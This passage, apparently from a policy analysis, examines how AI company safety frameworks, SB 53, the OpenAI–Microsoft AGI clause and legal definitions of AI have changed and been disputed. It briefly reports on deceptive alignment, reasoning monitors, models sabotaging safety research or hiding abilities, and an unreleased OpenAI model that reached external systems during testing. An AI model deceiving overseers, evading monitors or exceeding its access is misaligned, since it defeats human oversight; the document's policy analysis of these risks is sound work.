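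Under the 2023 wording, a model reached the "Critical" level for persuasion if it could convince almost anyone to act on a belief that went against their own interests. Mowshowitz writes in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that OpenAI removed persuasion because it did not fit the company's definition of severe harm. He found this reason unconvincing. Output from OpenAI's own model o3 also disputed it and recommended restoring persuasion at least as a research category, though a chatbot's output is weak evidence about the merits of its maker's policy.

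OpenAI's argument is reasonable for ordinary political advertising, which usage rules can address. It is weak for the old Critical level, which covered models that could persuade almost anyone to do almost anything. Such a model could presumably persuade an engineer to hand over a power station's passwords. Dropping the category loosened OpenAI's duty by removing a limit on releasing these models.

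Google DeepMind's first framework covered autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research, according to AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*. In September 2025, five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation. The two leading companies had considered much the same risk and disagreed about whether it belonged in a framework, which suggests that the technology alone doesn't determine either company's list of risks.

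Another of Google DeepMind's additions did follow a new technique. AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* records that in February 2025 the company began to cover deceptive alignment, where a model appears to share its developers' aims while pursuing others. One proposed safeguard was to monitor the model's written reasoning automatically, which is useful only if models reason in writing before they answer. Models that do this had become common only a few months earlier.

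In April 2026, Google DeepMind (2025) updated its Frontier Safety Framework to version 3.1, which added "tracked capability levels" in some fields alongside the existing critical ones and merged the sections on misalignment and machine-learning research. The review *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls the update an improvement overall but objects that the framework still relies on the company's own judgement, with limited outside accountability.

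OpenAI's 2025 rewrite also changed the consequences of a high rating. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would now consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one, though it had previously ruled out releasing anything above "medium". The comparison is a little unfair, because the old ratings applied after OpenAI had added safeguards, so a dangerous model with good enough safeguards could count as medium. But the exception for rivals was new, and it loosened OpenAI's commitment. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI promised to publicly announce any such adjustment and to keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

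### AI that speeds up AI research

All three companies worry about models that do AI research, because such models could make every other danger arrive sooner. The wording of the threshold for this capability has changed more than that of most other thresholds.

| Framework | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Anthropic 2.0 (October 2024) | AI can fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, or one year's progress equals two average years from 2018 to 2024 |
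| Anthropic 2.1 (March 2025) | The same two tests, as separate thresholds with separate safeguards |
| Anthropic 3.4 (July 2026) | AI can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or Anthropic observes or expects a doubling of the pace of progress, plausibly because of AI |
| OpenAI, second version, Critical level (April 2025) | AI is a superhuman researcher, or a new generation of models takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

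Progress multiplies from year to year, so doubling its pace means squaring the yearly growth. In Anthropic's example, compute and algorithms each improve threefold in a year, for a ninefold gain in total. At double the pace, the gain would be 9 × 9, or 81-fold. In 2024 Anthropic estimated the historical average at about 35-fold a year, so its threshold then was roughly thousandfold growth in a year.

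By early 2026 the wording had become less clear. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's framework referred to compressing two years of progress into one. Anthropic acknowledged that some readers could take this to mean doubling its researchers' productivity, and it ruled out that reading in version 3.1.

The difference is large, as a calculation in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) shows. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in its study of Anthropic. Progress comes from more training compute as well as better algorithms, so doubling the overall pace through algorithms alone means finding them perhaps two to three times as fast. Researchers also need computing power for experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of that two- to threefold increase, or four to nine times. Cotra raises the estimate to about ten times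 because good ideas get harder to find. Anthropic's staff informally reported a speed-up of about twelve times.

If the threshold referred to researchers' productivity, Anthropic would have passed it long before November 2026. Its clarification was still fair, because the 2024 version measured growth in effective compute, not researchers' output.

The removal of the entry-level researcher threshold is harder to defend as a clarification. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached that threshold, but added that ruling it out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and more subjective than it liked. Two weeks later it rewrote the whole policy. No threshold in version 3.4 mentions an entry-level researcher, and replacing the entire research staff is a much higher bar. Anthropic did keep one part of the old duty, and now has to discuss the risk of sabotage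 by its own models in every risk report, whether or not they have reached a research threshold.

The February rewrite also changed what a threshold is for. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025), Anthropic described the policy as a "public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Since version 3.0, the company has separated its own plans from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it "cannot commit to following" alone. It argues that if a careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful will set the pace.

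*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the British research institute GovAI, argues that honesty about such constraints is better than promises a company won't keep. It also warns that other companies may use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Both points seem right. The old promise may have been unrealistic, but the rewrite was the largest loosening of a duty in any of the three frameworks.

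*OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* criticizes OpenAI's fivefold test as too slow. It calculates that about three years' worth of progress could pass before the threshold was met, roughly equal to seven months at five times the normal pace. OpenAI also doesn't define "several months" or explain how to compare one generation of models with another.

### A threshold met in advance

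Anthropic announced on 10 November 2026 that it had met its threshold for accelerated progress. It did so in its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a document for investors ahead of its stock market listing. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the sentence in which Anthropic based the decision on future models and its "overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models.

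A day earlier, Anthropic had written in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the system card concerns a single model, while the other statement concerns the direction of the company's research. An expected doubling is also enough to meet the threshold, because the policy says "observe or expect". The 2024 version already counted growth that Anthropic had observed or projected.

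A company has good reason to act before benchmarks show faster progress, because they show it only after the research has been done. Anthropic admitted in its filing of 2 November that it had previously failed to identify an acceleration until after it happened.

METR had published its own findings five days before the announcement. Over eleven weeks, its researchers studied Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. METR takes no payment for such work, though the companies give it free use of their models, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026).

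METR, an outside evaluator, had already observed a rough doubling of the pace, while Anthropic relied on results still to come. Cotra concluded from METR's report that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. But the estimate is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. The policy's test is also stricter than METR's comparison. Mowshowitz explains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that METR compared the current pace with that of March 2024 to October 2025. The policy requires double the fastest pace Anthropic had sustained, without much help from AI, over at least three generations of models, and a company can easily reach twice its average pace without meeting that test.

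The threshold may have been met months earlier. In its August risk report, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) quotes the private version as calling it "plausible" that Anthropic had exceeded a factor of two overall. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. In Anthropic's ninefold example, a factor of 1.97 would mean growth of about 76-fold, while a factor of 2 would mean 81-fold. The available measurements are far too imprecise to detect that difference.

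METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that Anthropic had plausibly crossed the threshold with its models of 15 July, though it agrees that the catastrophic risk from those models was low. Zinner adds that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking Anthropic had not crossed it by then. METR (2026) had already found in May that the company's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because it relied on a small staff survey.

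Readers cannot settle the matter themselves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. The redacted material includes forecasts for future models, which the November decision depends on. Anthropic did not specify which models it meant or when it expected the doubling.

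It is unclear how much practical effect the decision has. Anthropic plans to log and analyse all its critical AI development, attempt ambitious security research, and test its models' behaviour more systematically. At the same threshold, version 2.1 would have required security strong enough to keep governments from stealing the model weights. In version 3.4, Anthropic recommends similar security to the industry but does not commit to it. The February rewrite therefore affected the company's duties more than any delay between July and November did.

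Anthropic must also obtain a full outside review of any heavily redacted risk report that covers a "highly capable" model, defined as one that the company concludes has crossed the threshold for AI research. If the threshold has been met only because of future models, Anthropic could argue that no current model is highly capable and that the requirement does not yet apply. It has not made that argument, and it already works with METR. Two days after the filing, Zinner noted that the company was still "evaluating the implications" of its decision.

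### What a statute adds

Before 2026, critics could do little more than embarrass a company that ignored its safety framework. California's SB 53 now requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, which makes a company's own wording legally binding. It also prohibits them from making materially false or misleading statements about their compliance, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

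The law specifies the topics a safety framework must cover and leaves the details, including the thresholds, to the company. New York and Illinois have also adopted this approach. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends it on the grounds that AI changes faster than detailed rules can.

A company can still amend its framework. It has to review the text at least once a year, and if it makes a material change, it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. The justification can come after the change has taken effect, and no official has to approve the change or find the justification convincing.

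| What the company does | Likely result under SB 53 |
|---|---|
| Skips a test that its framework requires | Violation |
| Removes the test from the framework, then releases the model | Lawful, if it publishes the new text and a justification in time |
| Releases the model and argues that the framework never required the test | Depends on how a court reads the framework |
| Breaks a promise in a separate voluntary policy | No breach of the duty to follow the framework, though public statements about the promise could be misleading |

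The last case matters for Anthropic, which handles duties beyond its Responsible Scaling Policy in separate compliance documents. The policy also uses "catastrophic risk" in the ordinary sense, not as California defines it. A mistake about whether progress has doubled would therefore not automatically violate SB 53. The November statement carries more legal risk as part of a share offering, because investors can sue over material misstatements in the registration documents.

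Making safety frameworks legally enforceable also gives companies a reason to promise less, because a developer that commits to little more than the law requires has fewer promises it could break. Anthropic replaced its firmest commitments less than two months after SB 53 took effect, but it cited competition between developers as the reason, and nothing suggests that the law was the cause.

### GPT-5.3-Codex and an unclear condition

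In February 2026, the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, made the first prominent accusation under SB 53. It alleged that OpenAI had broken its own safety framework, and therefore the law, with GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for long programming tasks. This was the first release that OpenAI treated as "High" in cybersecurity. The company took precautions although it had no definitive evidence that the model reached that level.

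According to Fortune (2026), the Midas Project argued that OpenAI's framework called for special safeguards when a model posed a high cybersecurity risk. These safeguards were meant to stop the model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities, and the group said OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place before release. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". On OpenAI's reading, the safeguards were necessary only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction (Fortune, 2026).

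The dispute comes down to whether there is one condition or two.

| Model | Midas Project's reading | OpenAI's reading |
|---|---|---|
| High cyber risk, with long-range autonomy | Safeguards required | Safeguards required |
| High cyber risk, without long-range autonomy | Safeguards required | Safeguards not required |

The framework's wording was already ambiguous ten months before anyone had a stake in its interpretation. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the April 2025 version, listed these safeguards for large-scale internal use as a consequence of high cyber capability, but added "probably". It tentatively favoured the Midas Project's interpretation.

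OpenAI's interpretation also makes some practical sense, because a model that needs instructions at every step has less opportunity to sabotage anything. But this interpretation makes the duty depend on long-range autonomy, one of the research categories for which OpenAI had set no threshold. The company would have to decide whether a model had enough autonomy without having said how much was enough. OpenAI had assumed the worst about cybersecurity because it lacked definitive evidence. If it had been as cautious about autonomy, the safeguards would have applied under either interpretation.

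OpenAI explained its interpretation in the safety report released with the model. OpenAI had nothing to amend if this only clarified what the framework had always meant, but if it added a condition, it was arguably a material change, and SB 53 would have required a revised framework and a justification. A court might also apply a rule from contract law, under which judges often read an unclear term against the party that wrote it. It is an open question whether that rule fits a document that a company writes under a statute, and there is no sign that a court has considered it.

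The dispute exposed a weakness in the wording, but nobody seems to have shown that GPT-5.3-Codex deceived or sabotaged anyone. More worryingly, in the summer of 2026 a later, unreleased OpenAI model got into external systems during internal cybersecurity testing. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI told Fortune (2026) that it looked "awfully like" the model had met the framework's Critical level, at which OpenAI must have further safeguards in place before continuing development.

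OpenAI has since concluded that it "cannot rule out" that a model has reached Critical cyber capabilities, the highest danger level in its framework. The 2025 framework had not specified safeguards for that level. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that in August OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run and began preparing another version of the framework. SB 53 allows OpenAI to write the rules for this level after a model may already have reached it, provided that the company publishes the new wording and its reasons within 30 days of a material change.

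## Promises and contracts that depend on "artificial general intelligence"

OpenAI's safety framework sets thresholds for separate dangers, such as cyberattacks. An older promise, in the company's Charter of April 2018, depends on AI reaching a level of overall ability called artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means AI that can do most of what people can do. OpenAI's contract with Microsoft depended on the same term from 2019 to 2026.

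### Four uncertain words in the Charter

OpenAI's Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition is based on what the systems can do, so a new kind of neural network would not make it out of date. OpenAI also promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project", because it was worried about a race in the last stages of development that left no time for safety. *Planning for AGI and beyond*, a later OpenAI essay, mentions the promise again.

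OpenAI did not specify whether "most" refers to jobs, tasks, hours or pay, and the choice can change whether a system qualifies. For example, if an economy had 60 cleaners and carers earning $20,000 a year each and 40 lawyers and programmers earning $60,000 each, a system that outperformed only the lawyers and programmers would cover 40% of the workers but two-thirds of the wages.

"Economically valuable" leaves out unpaid work, such as looking after one's own children, but apparently includes physical work, in which case AGI would need robots. The definition also doesn't fix a date for judging which work is valuable. When a machine can do a task cheaply, the task's price usually falls, and people move into work that machines can't do yet. This can produce a version of the AI effect in which a task counts for less once machines can do it because its price has fallen, not because attitudes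 have changed.

"Outperform" could refer to quality, speed or cost, and the comparison could be with an average worker or the best one. A model might translate a contract in a minute for a few cents, but slightly less accurately than a professional translator. Many businesses would choose the model, but a court might still require a human translator.

OpenAI attached a number only to "close". It wrote that a typical trigger for its promise might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years", and left the details to case-by-case agreements. It did not specify whose forecast counts. If its own staff gave a rival a 40% chance and outside experts gave it 60%, only the outsiders would think OpenAI had to stop. "Success" also means building AGI, so the forecasters would first have to agree on the other three terms.

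One can reasonably argue that the trigger has already been met. In January 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in a blog post quoted by Weitzel that the company was confident it knew how to build AGI "as we have traditionally understood it". If that was true, a rival with models about as good probably had a fair chance of building it within two years. OpenAI kept competing, and could answer that the rival was not value-aligned, or that no rival was ahead, since the promise covers only a project that gets close "before we do". Both judgements are left to OpenAI, because the Charter names nobody else to make them.

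It is also unclear whether the promise still stands. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) sets out five principles that neither define AGI nor mention stepping aside. Euronews (2026) reported that OpenAI would no longer step aside for a safer competitor. That goes further than Altman did. He didn't withdraw the promise, and he expected periods of collaboration with "other AGI efforts" to solve safety problems. The Charter, including the promise, was still on OpenAI's website in August 2026. Altman's silence about the promise is awkward because he committed to being transparent about changes to the company's principles.

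### Had machines already met the definition by 1901?

Weitzel argues that under OpenAI's definition, "we developed general AI in the Victorian Era", because by 1901 machines had taken over most of the economically valuable work that people did in 1700. Spinning machines alone displaced between 8% and 20% of English labourers, and turning a field took eight hours with a steel plough, compared with 96 with a spade.

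A plough is not "highly autonomous", since somebody had to guide it for all eight of those hours. Weitzel anticipates this reply and refers to a later discussion, which argues that nearly every program has some autonomy. A computer that displays a picture of a dog, for instance, sets the colour of about two million pixels without the user choosing any of them. But that argument is aimed at laws that cover systems with "varying levels of autonomy", where a trace may be enough. OpenAI's word "highly" sets a much stricter requirement, and Weitzel advises legislators to require "substantial" autonomy. The phrase therefore excludes ploughs and spinning machines, but it doesn't specify how much supervision a modern system could have and still qualify.

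The objection is stronger if it is about which year's work counts. If fully automatic farms and mills did everything people were paid for in 1700, they would meet the definition by the standards of 1700, even if none of them could write a letter. OpenAI presumably meant present-day work, but it wrote the Charter in 2018.

Weitzel also notes that if software did 49% of the work and robots did another 49%, no single system would outperform people at most of it, even though machines would be doing nearly all of it. The Charter's plural "systems" can be read as counting them together, but the contract with Microsoft could not be read that way.

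### What AGI would have cost Microsoft

In July 2019, OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft (Willison, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, 2026). The contract became public only in 2026. TechYes' *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026) quotes the contract's definition of AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI's Charter uses the same wording in the plural.

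Under a clause in its contract with OpenAI, Microsoft would lose rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI reached AGI. Willison says all of Microsoft's commercial rights would become void, but the phrase "pre-AGI technologies" suggests that it might have kept rights to the older models. According to *AI Bromance Turns Turbulent*, the clause was meant to prevent commercial exploitation or abuse of AGI. But it let OpenAI's board declare that AGI had arrived, so the board could use it to leave the contract, or threaten to use it to get better terms.

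Jin (2025), in *OpenAI's Future with Microsoft Hangs on the Limits of AI Intelligence*, reports that some Microsoft executives in 2019 thought the clause "arbitrary and unenforceable", but that Microsoft was so far behind in AI that its chief executive, Satya Nadella, accepted it. The contract also restricted Microsoft from developing AGI on its own, so the company needed to know what the term meant before it could tell what its researchers were allowed to build.

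A 2023 agreement reportedly included a profit test for AGI. Under it, OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total. Willison quotes a report that mentions only this test, while The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes it as an addition to wording like the Charter's. If profit were the only test, a very successful advertising business built on an ordinary chatbot could count as AGI.

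In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that a panel of independent experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI (Microsoft, 2025). Much less now depended on the panel's decision, because Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including any built after AGI. Verification would still end Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue and its access to the confidential methods OpenAI used to develop models, but that access would end in 2030 even without verification.

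The October agreement also allowed Microsoft to pursue AGI independently. If it used OpenAI's technology to do so before anyone had declared AGI, its models would be subject to compute thresholds well above what the leading models of the time had used. The companies needed a limit that engineers could check in advance, so they used a count of computing operations, even in a contract about AGI.

In February 2026 the two companies said that the contractual definition of AGI was unchanged. Two months later they replaced the main terms with dates. Microsoft (2026) announced that its licence would run until 2032 but would no longer be exclusive, and that OpenAI would pay it a share of revenue until 2030, up to a cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison takes those words to mean that the AGI clause has ended, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reports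 the same. They are very probably right, but the announcement is a short summary that does not mention the confidential research methods, so the panel might still have a role there.

The table shows what would have happened under each version if OpenAI had built a system that plainly fitted the Charter's description.

| Agreement | What counts as AGI | Effect on Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | One system that fits the Charter's description | Loses its rights, at least to the new system |
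| 2023, as reported | Systems able to generate about $100 billion in profits for early investors, perhaps as well as fitting the description | Keeps its rights until OpenAI meets the profit test |
| October 2025 | A declaration by OpenAI that an expert panel has verified | Keeps models and products until 2032; loses exclusive rights, its revenue share and access to research methods |
| April 2026 | Not mentioned in the announced terms | Licence until 2032 and payments until 2030, whatever OpenAI builds |

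### Why a sum, a panel and then a date

A description of AGI can work well enough in a mission statement, where people may disagree about it for years without anyone losing money, but in a contract two parties with opposite interests have to apply it on a particular day. OpenAI stood to gain from an early declaration of AGI and Microsoft from a late one, and the description could support either position.

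The $100 billion figure made commercial sense. OpenAI capped what its investors could earn at the time, and the figure was roughly the total they could receive. Microsoft would therefore keep its rights until OpenAI was able to pay the early investors in full. But profit is a poor measure of how advanced a technology is, since OpenAI could build a superhuman system and give it away, or make a large profit from a mediocre one.

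The test was also less precise than its dollar figure suggests, because the reported wording required only the "ability" to generate the profits. The Decoder notes that OpenAI was making a loss and did not expect an annual profit until 2029. If it then earned $10 billion a year for these investors, it would reach the total at the end of 2038. But OpenAI could have used a forecast to claim years earlier that it had met the test, and Microsoft could have disputed that forecast.

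A panel makes it harder for one side to declare AGI when it suits them, but the experts still need a definition of what they are verifying, and experts disagree about AGI at least as much as companies do. The 2025 agreement limited the damage a bad decision could do by reducing what the panel could affect. The most valuable rights, those to models and products, already had a fixed end date.

Dates are easy to apply, and investors can put a price on a licence that ends in 2032. But the contract no longer serves the purpose of the 2019 clause. If OpenAI builds AGI in 2028, Microsoft may sell it, and nothing in the announced terms keeps it out of commercial use.

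OpenAI never declared AGI under the contract, so no rights changed hands because of a mistaken judgment about whether a system was AGI. The vague wording caused harm earlier, in bargaining, because Microsoft had to negotiate over an event that OpenAI could announce. According to Jin, by mid-2025 Microsoft was trying to get the clause removed or to secure access to OpenAI's technology after AGI.

### What the courts did with the term

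In February 2024, Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, first asked a court to decide what counted as AGI. He argued in a California state court that GPT-4 was already AGI and so outside Microsoft's licence. He relied partly on a paper in which Microsoft's own researchers had called GPT-4 an early and incomplete version of AGI. Musk dropped that case in June, before the court ruled on the question, and later that year brought the federal case that went to trial. The defendants in the federal case included Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and Microsoft (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

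OpenAI's filings did not clarify the term. In its counterclaims, OpenAI (2025) described AGI as AI "with the ability to outperform humans", without mentioning autonomy or economic value. Read literally, this would include Deep Blue, which outperformed every human at chess. The company was probably just summarising its mission for the judge. But *Our vision for the future of AGI*, on OpenAI's website, had defined AGI differently, as systems "generally smarter than humans", so a lawyer trying to hold the company to a single meaning would have had at least three to choose from.

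At the trial in Oakland in spring 2026, Musk alleged that OpenAI had breached a charitable trust, in part by abandoning its mission of ensuring that AGI benefits humanity. The Information reported that the lawyers hardly discussed the meaning of AGI directly, even though the mission refers to it. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers told jurors that "this isn't a technical case". She also barred both sides from going into detail about the risks of AGI, because the issue was whether OpenAI had breached the trust.

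The jury never reached that issue either. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that after two hours of deliberation the jury found Musk had sued too late, and the judge adopted its advisory verdict and dismissed the claims. *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost*, from the University of Western Australia, points out that a ruling on a deadline does not decide whether the complaint was right. Musk has said he will appeal, but an appeal about timing is unlikely to produce a legal definition of AGI. The case's most useful contribution on the subject was the 2019 contract, made public as a trial exhibit.

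### Two attempts to measure it

Researchers have tried to replace the description with a testable one. *Levels of AGI* (Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2023) treated AGI as a matter of degree, rating systems on how well they perform and how wide a range of non-physical tasks they can do. An "emerging" system is about as good as an unskilled person, or somewhat better. A "competent" one matches at least the median skilled adult, an "expert" one reaches the 90th percentile, and a "virtuoso" the 99th. A "superhuman" system outperforms everyone. The paper placed the chatbots of 2023 at the emerging level for general ability, while narrow systems had already reached higher levels at particular tasks.

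Defining "outperform" as a percentile of skilled adults clears up one of the Charter's uncertain words. "Most" is still uncertain, because Morris and colleagues described what a good set of test tasks should look like but did not supply one. Two examiners could therefore choose different tasks and put the same model at different levels.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) does supply tests for AGI, which it defines as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It divides human thought into ten equally weighted areas, based on a long-established psychological theory of intelligence. These include general knowledge, mathematics, reasoning about new problems, vision, speed and several kinds of memory. GPT-4 scored 27% overall and GPT-5 scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but none for storing new long-term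 memories, because it did not keep what it learned from one conversation to the next.

Those scores date from October 2025, and newer models would presumably do better. The method is easier to check than anything in the Charter or the Microsoft contract, because anyone can dispute a particular score. But giving every area equal weight is a choice. A model with full marks in nine areas and none for long-term memory would score 90%, yet it could not learn a job over several months as a new employee does. A model that was slightly weak in every area could also score 90%, and an employer might find it far more useful.

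Neither scale could easily have replaced the Microsoft clause. Both measure thinking, while the Charter's test is economic, so a system could meet the Charter's test and fall short on either scale, or the reverse. A company with billions of dollars at stake would also have a strong reason to train its models on the chosen scale's tests, or to avoid passing them.

### From AGI to superintelligence

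Companies have begun to name superintelligence as their goal. In the January 2025 post that Weitzel quotes, Altman wrote that OpenAI was beginning to aim beyond AGI, "to superintelligence in the true sense of the word". Meta named its AI division Meta Superintelligence Labs that summer. In the 2026 principles, Altman still uses "AGI" for OpenAI's mission but warns of a few companies "using and controlling superintelligence", and defines neither term. This change weakens promises tied to AGI, because a company can treat AGI as a milestone it has nearly passed without ever announcing that it has reached it.

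Superintelligence usually means AI that is far better than people at almost everything, but a bill that US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025 sets a lower standard for performance. Under the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, an "artificial superintelligence" must be able to work on its own for long periods towards broad goals, match or exceed human performance in most areas, and have the potential to change itself in ways that could escape human control. An AI could meet the performance condition by only matching people, which is closer to what most researchers call AGI. Morris and colleagues reserved their superhuman level for systems that outperform everyone, so a system could be superintelligent under the bill and still be three levels below superhuman on their scale.

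The loose definition would probably do little harm, because the bill's main duty does not depend on it. Developers would have to submit a model for government testing if its training had used more than 10^26 operations, whether or not anyone thought it superintelligent.

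## Does naming a function last longer than naming a technique?

A rule that names a function usually lasts longer than one that names a technique when engineers change how they build a system. California's rules on automated decisions treat a neural network and a hand-written formula alike. The US control on satellite-image software named a technique, and a new kind of network fell outside it nine months after it took effect. But new techniques caused the trouble in only a minority of the eight cases, and rules that named a function had other problems.

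### The eight cases compared

| Case | What the scope clause was tied to | How long the wording stood | What changed | Error | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nevada's vehicle law | AI, sensors and GPS together | 2011 to 2013 | Very little; the list described one company's car | Under-inclusive | Regulation in 2012, new statutes in 2013 and 2017 |
| Export control on satellite-image software | One kind of neural network, plus other features | 2020 to 2023 | Vision transformers appeared | Under-inclusive | None; it almost certainly lapsed |
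| EU AI Act, 2021 proposal | A list of techniques, and each product's "intended purpose" | Replaced before enactment | Governments objected to the list; general-purpose models spread | The list was over-inclusive, the purpose test under-inclusive | General definition, a chapter on models, then guidelines |
| Compute thresholds | Operations used in training | Still in force in the EU and California | Cheaper training, larger data centres | Could become both | The Commission can amend; states need a new law |
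| New York City's hiring law | How much the software counts in the decision | Still in force | Nothing technical; the city's department read the law narrowly | Under-inclusive | None so far |
| Voluntary pledges | Being at or beyond the "frontier" | Since 2023 and 2024, with no end date | Newer models raised the baseline, on one reading | Under-inclusive on that reading | None; California's law partly replaces them |
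| Company safety frameworks | Capabilities the company selects | Often only months | Training methods, competition, the company's own views | Some dangers dropped, others added | The company rewrites the text |
| Microsoft's AGI clause | A description of AGI | 2019 to 2026, with changes on the way | The money at stake grew | Unclear, since nobody applied it | A profit test, then a panel, then dates |

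New methods clearly made the wording out of date in two cases. Vision transformers fell outside the export control, and more efficient training let DeepSeek build a leading model far below the compute thresholds. Reinforcement learning contributed to a third case by making Anthropic's old trigger for new tests hard to calculate. In the other cases, the wording was too narrow from the start, or someone with an interest in its meaning interpreted it.

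The problem often came from a term used alongside the definition of the technology. A driverless taxi met Nevada's definition of an autonomous vehicle, but the word "operator" could have made its passenger liable for its traffic offences. Similar problems came from "intended purpose" in the EU's proposal, "substantially assist" in New York City's law and "current" in the White House pledge. None of these terms names a technique, so naming a function instead would not have prevented the problems.

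The cases differ most in who could fix the wording and what those people wanted. Nevada's carmakers asked for a clearer definition, and legislators wrote one within two years. A company that finds its own safety framework inconvenient can strengthen or weaken it much faster.

Eight cases chosen because their wording looked likely to go out of date cannot show how often definitions fail. A definition that works for thirty years is easy to miss because it produces no hearings, lawsuits or law-firm memos. Officials also tend to name a technique when they want a narrow rule, as the Bureau of Industry and Security may have wanted for satellite software, so a definition's short life may reflect a narrow purpose more than bad drafting.

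### The case for naming a function

Lawyers usually call this approach technology neutrality. The US Copyright Act, for example, defines a copy as an object in which someone has fixed a work "by any method now known or later developed". Its drafters in the 1970s knew paper and photographic film, but the definition also covers a novel stored on a memory chip.

*Taking Sides on Technology Neutrality* (Reed, 2007) identifies three aims behind calls for neutrality: making a law last, treating online and offline activity alike, and encouraging people to adopt a technology. These aims can conflict. For example, a law meant to encourage electronic signatures might name an approved cryptographic method so that businesses know which signatures a court will accept, but the law would then go out of date when the method did.

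Koops (2006), in *Should ICT Regulation Be Technology-Neutral?*, describes a trade-off between durability and legal certainty. Legislators should avoid naming particular technologies enough for the law to last, but only so far as people can still understand what the law requires of them. The right balance depends on factors such as the law's goal, how fast the technology is changing and how urgently people need certainty. On that view, Nevada's carmakers had good reason to want a specific list of excluded features in 2013, even though some of the names on it might become outdated.

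In *Defining the scope of AI regulations* (2019), the legal scholar Jonas Schuett applies similar thinking to AI. Schuett sets six requirements for a legal definition, based on EU and US law and good drafting practice. A definition should not cover too much or too little, and it should be precise, understandable, practicable (usable with information people normally have) and flexible enough to accommodate technical progress. Schuett then scores the term "AI" and three alternatives against these requirements. In the table, "yes" means that kind of definition meets the requirement.

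| Requirement | The term "AI" | Technical approaches | Applications | Capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not over-inclusive | No | No | Yes | No |
| Not under-inclusive | No | No | No | No |
| Precise | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Understandable | Debatable | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Practicable | Debatable | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Flexible | Yes | Unknown | Debatable | Yes |

Schuett concludes that lawmakers should drop the term AI and name the designs, uses and capabilities that create the risk they are worried about. Uses and capabilities are both functions, since neither depends on how a system works. Schuett scores definitions by function higher on flexibility than definitions by technique, because nobody knows whether engineers will keep using today's techniques. But Schuett admits that the scoring is subjective, and even by these scores, a definition by function can leave out systems that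 matter.

The term "AI" does surprisingly well on flexibility, according to Schuett, because some definitions are decades old and still usable. The AI effect changes what people casually call AI, but not necessarily what a written definition covers. That is right for a definition that lists outputs, such as the OECD's, but less convincing for one that refers to tasks that "normally" require human intelligence, because the AI effect can still narrow it.

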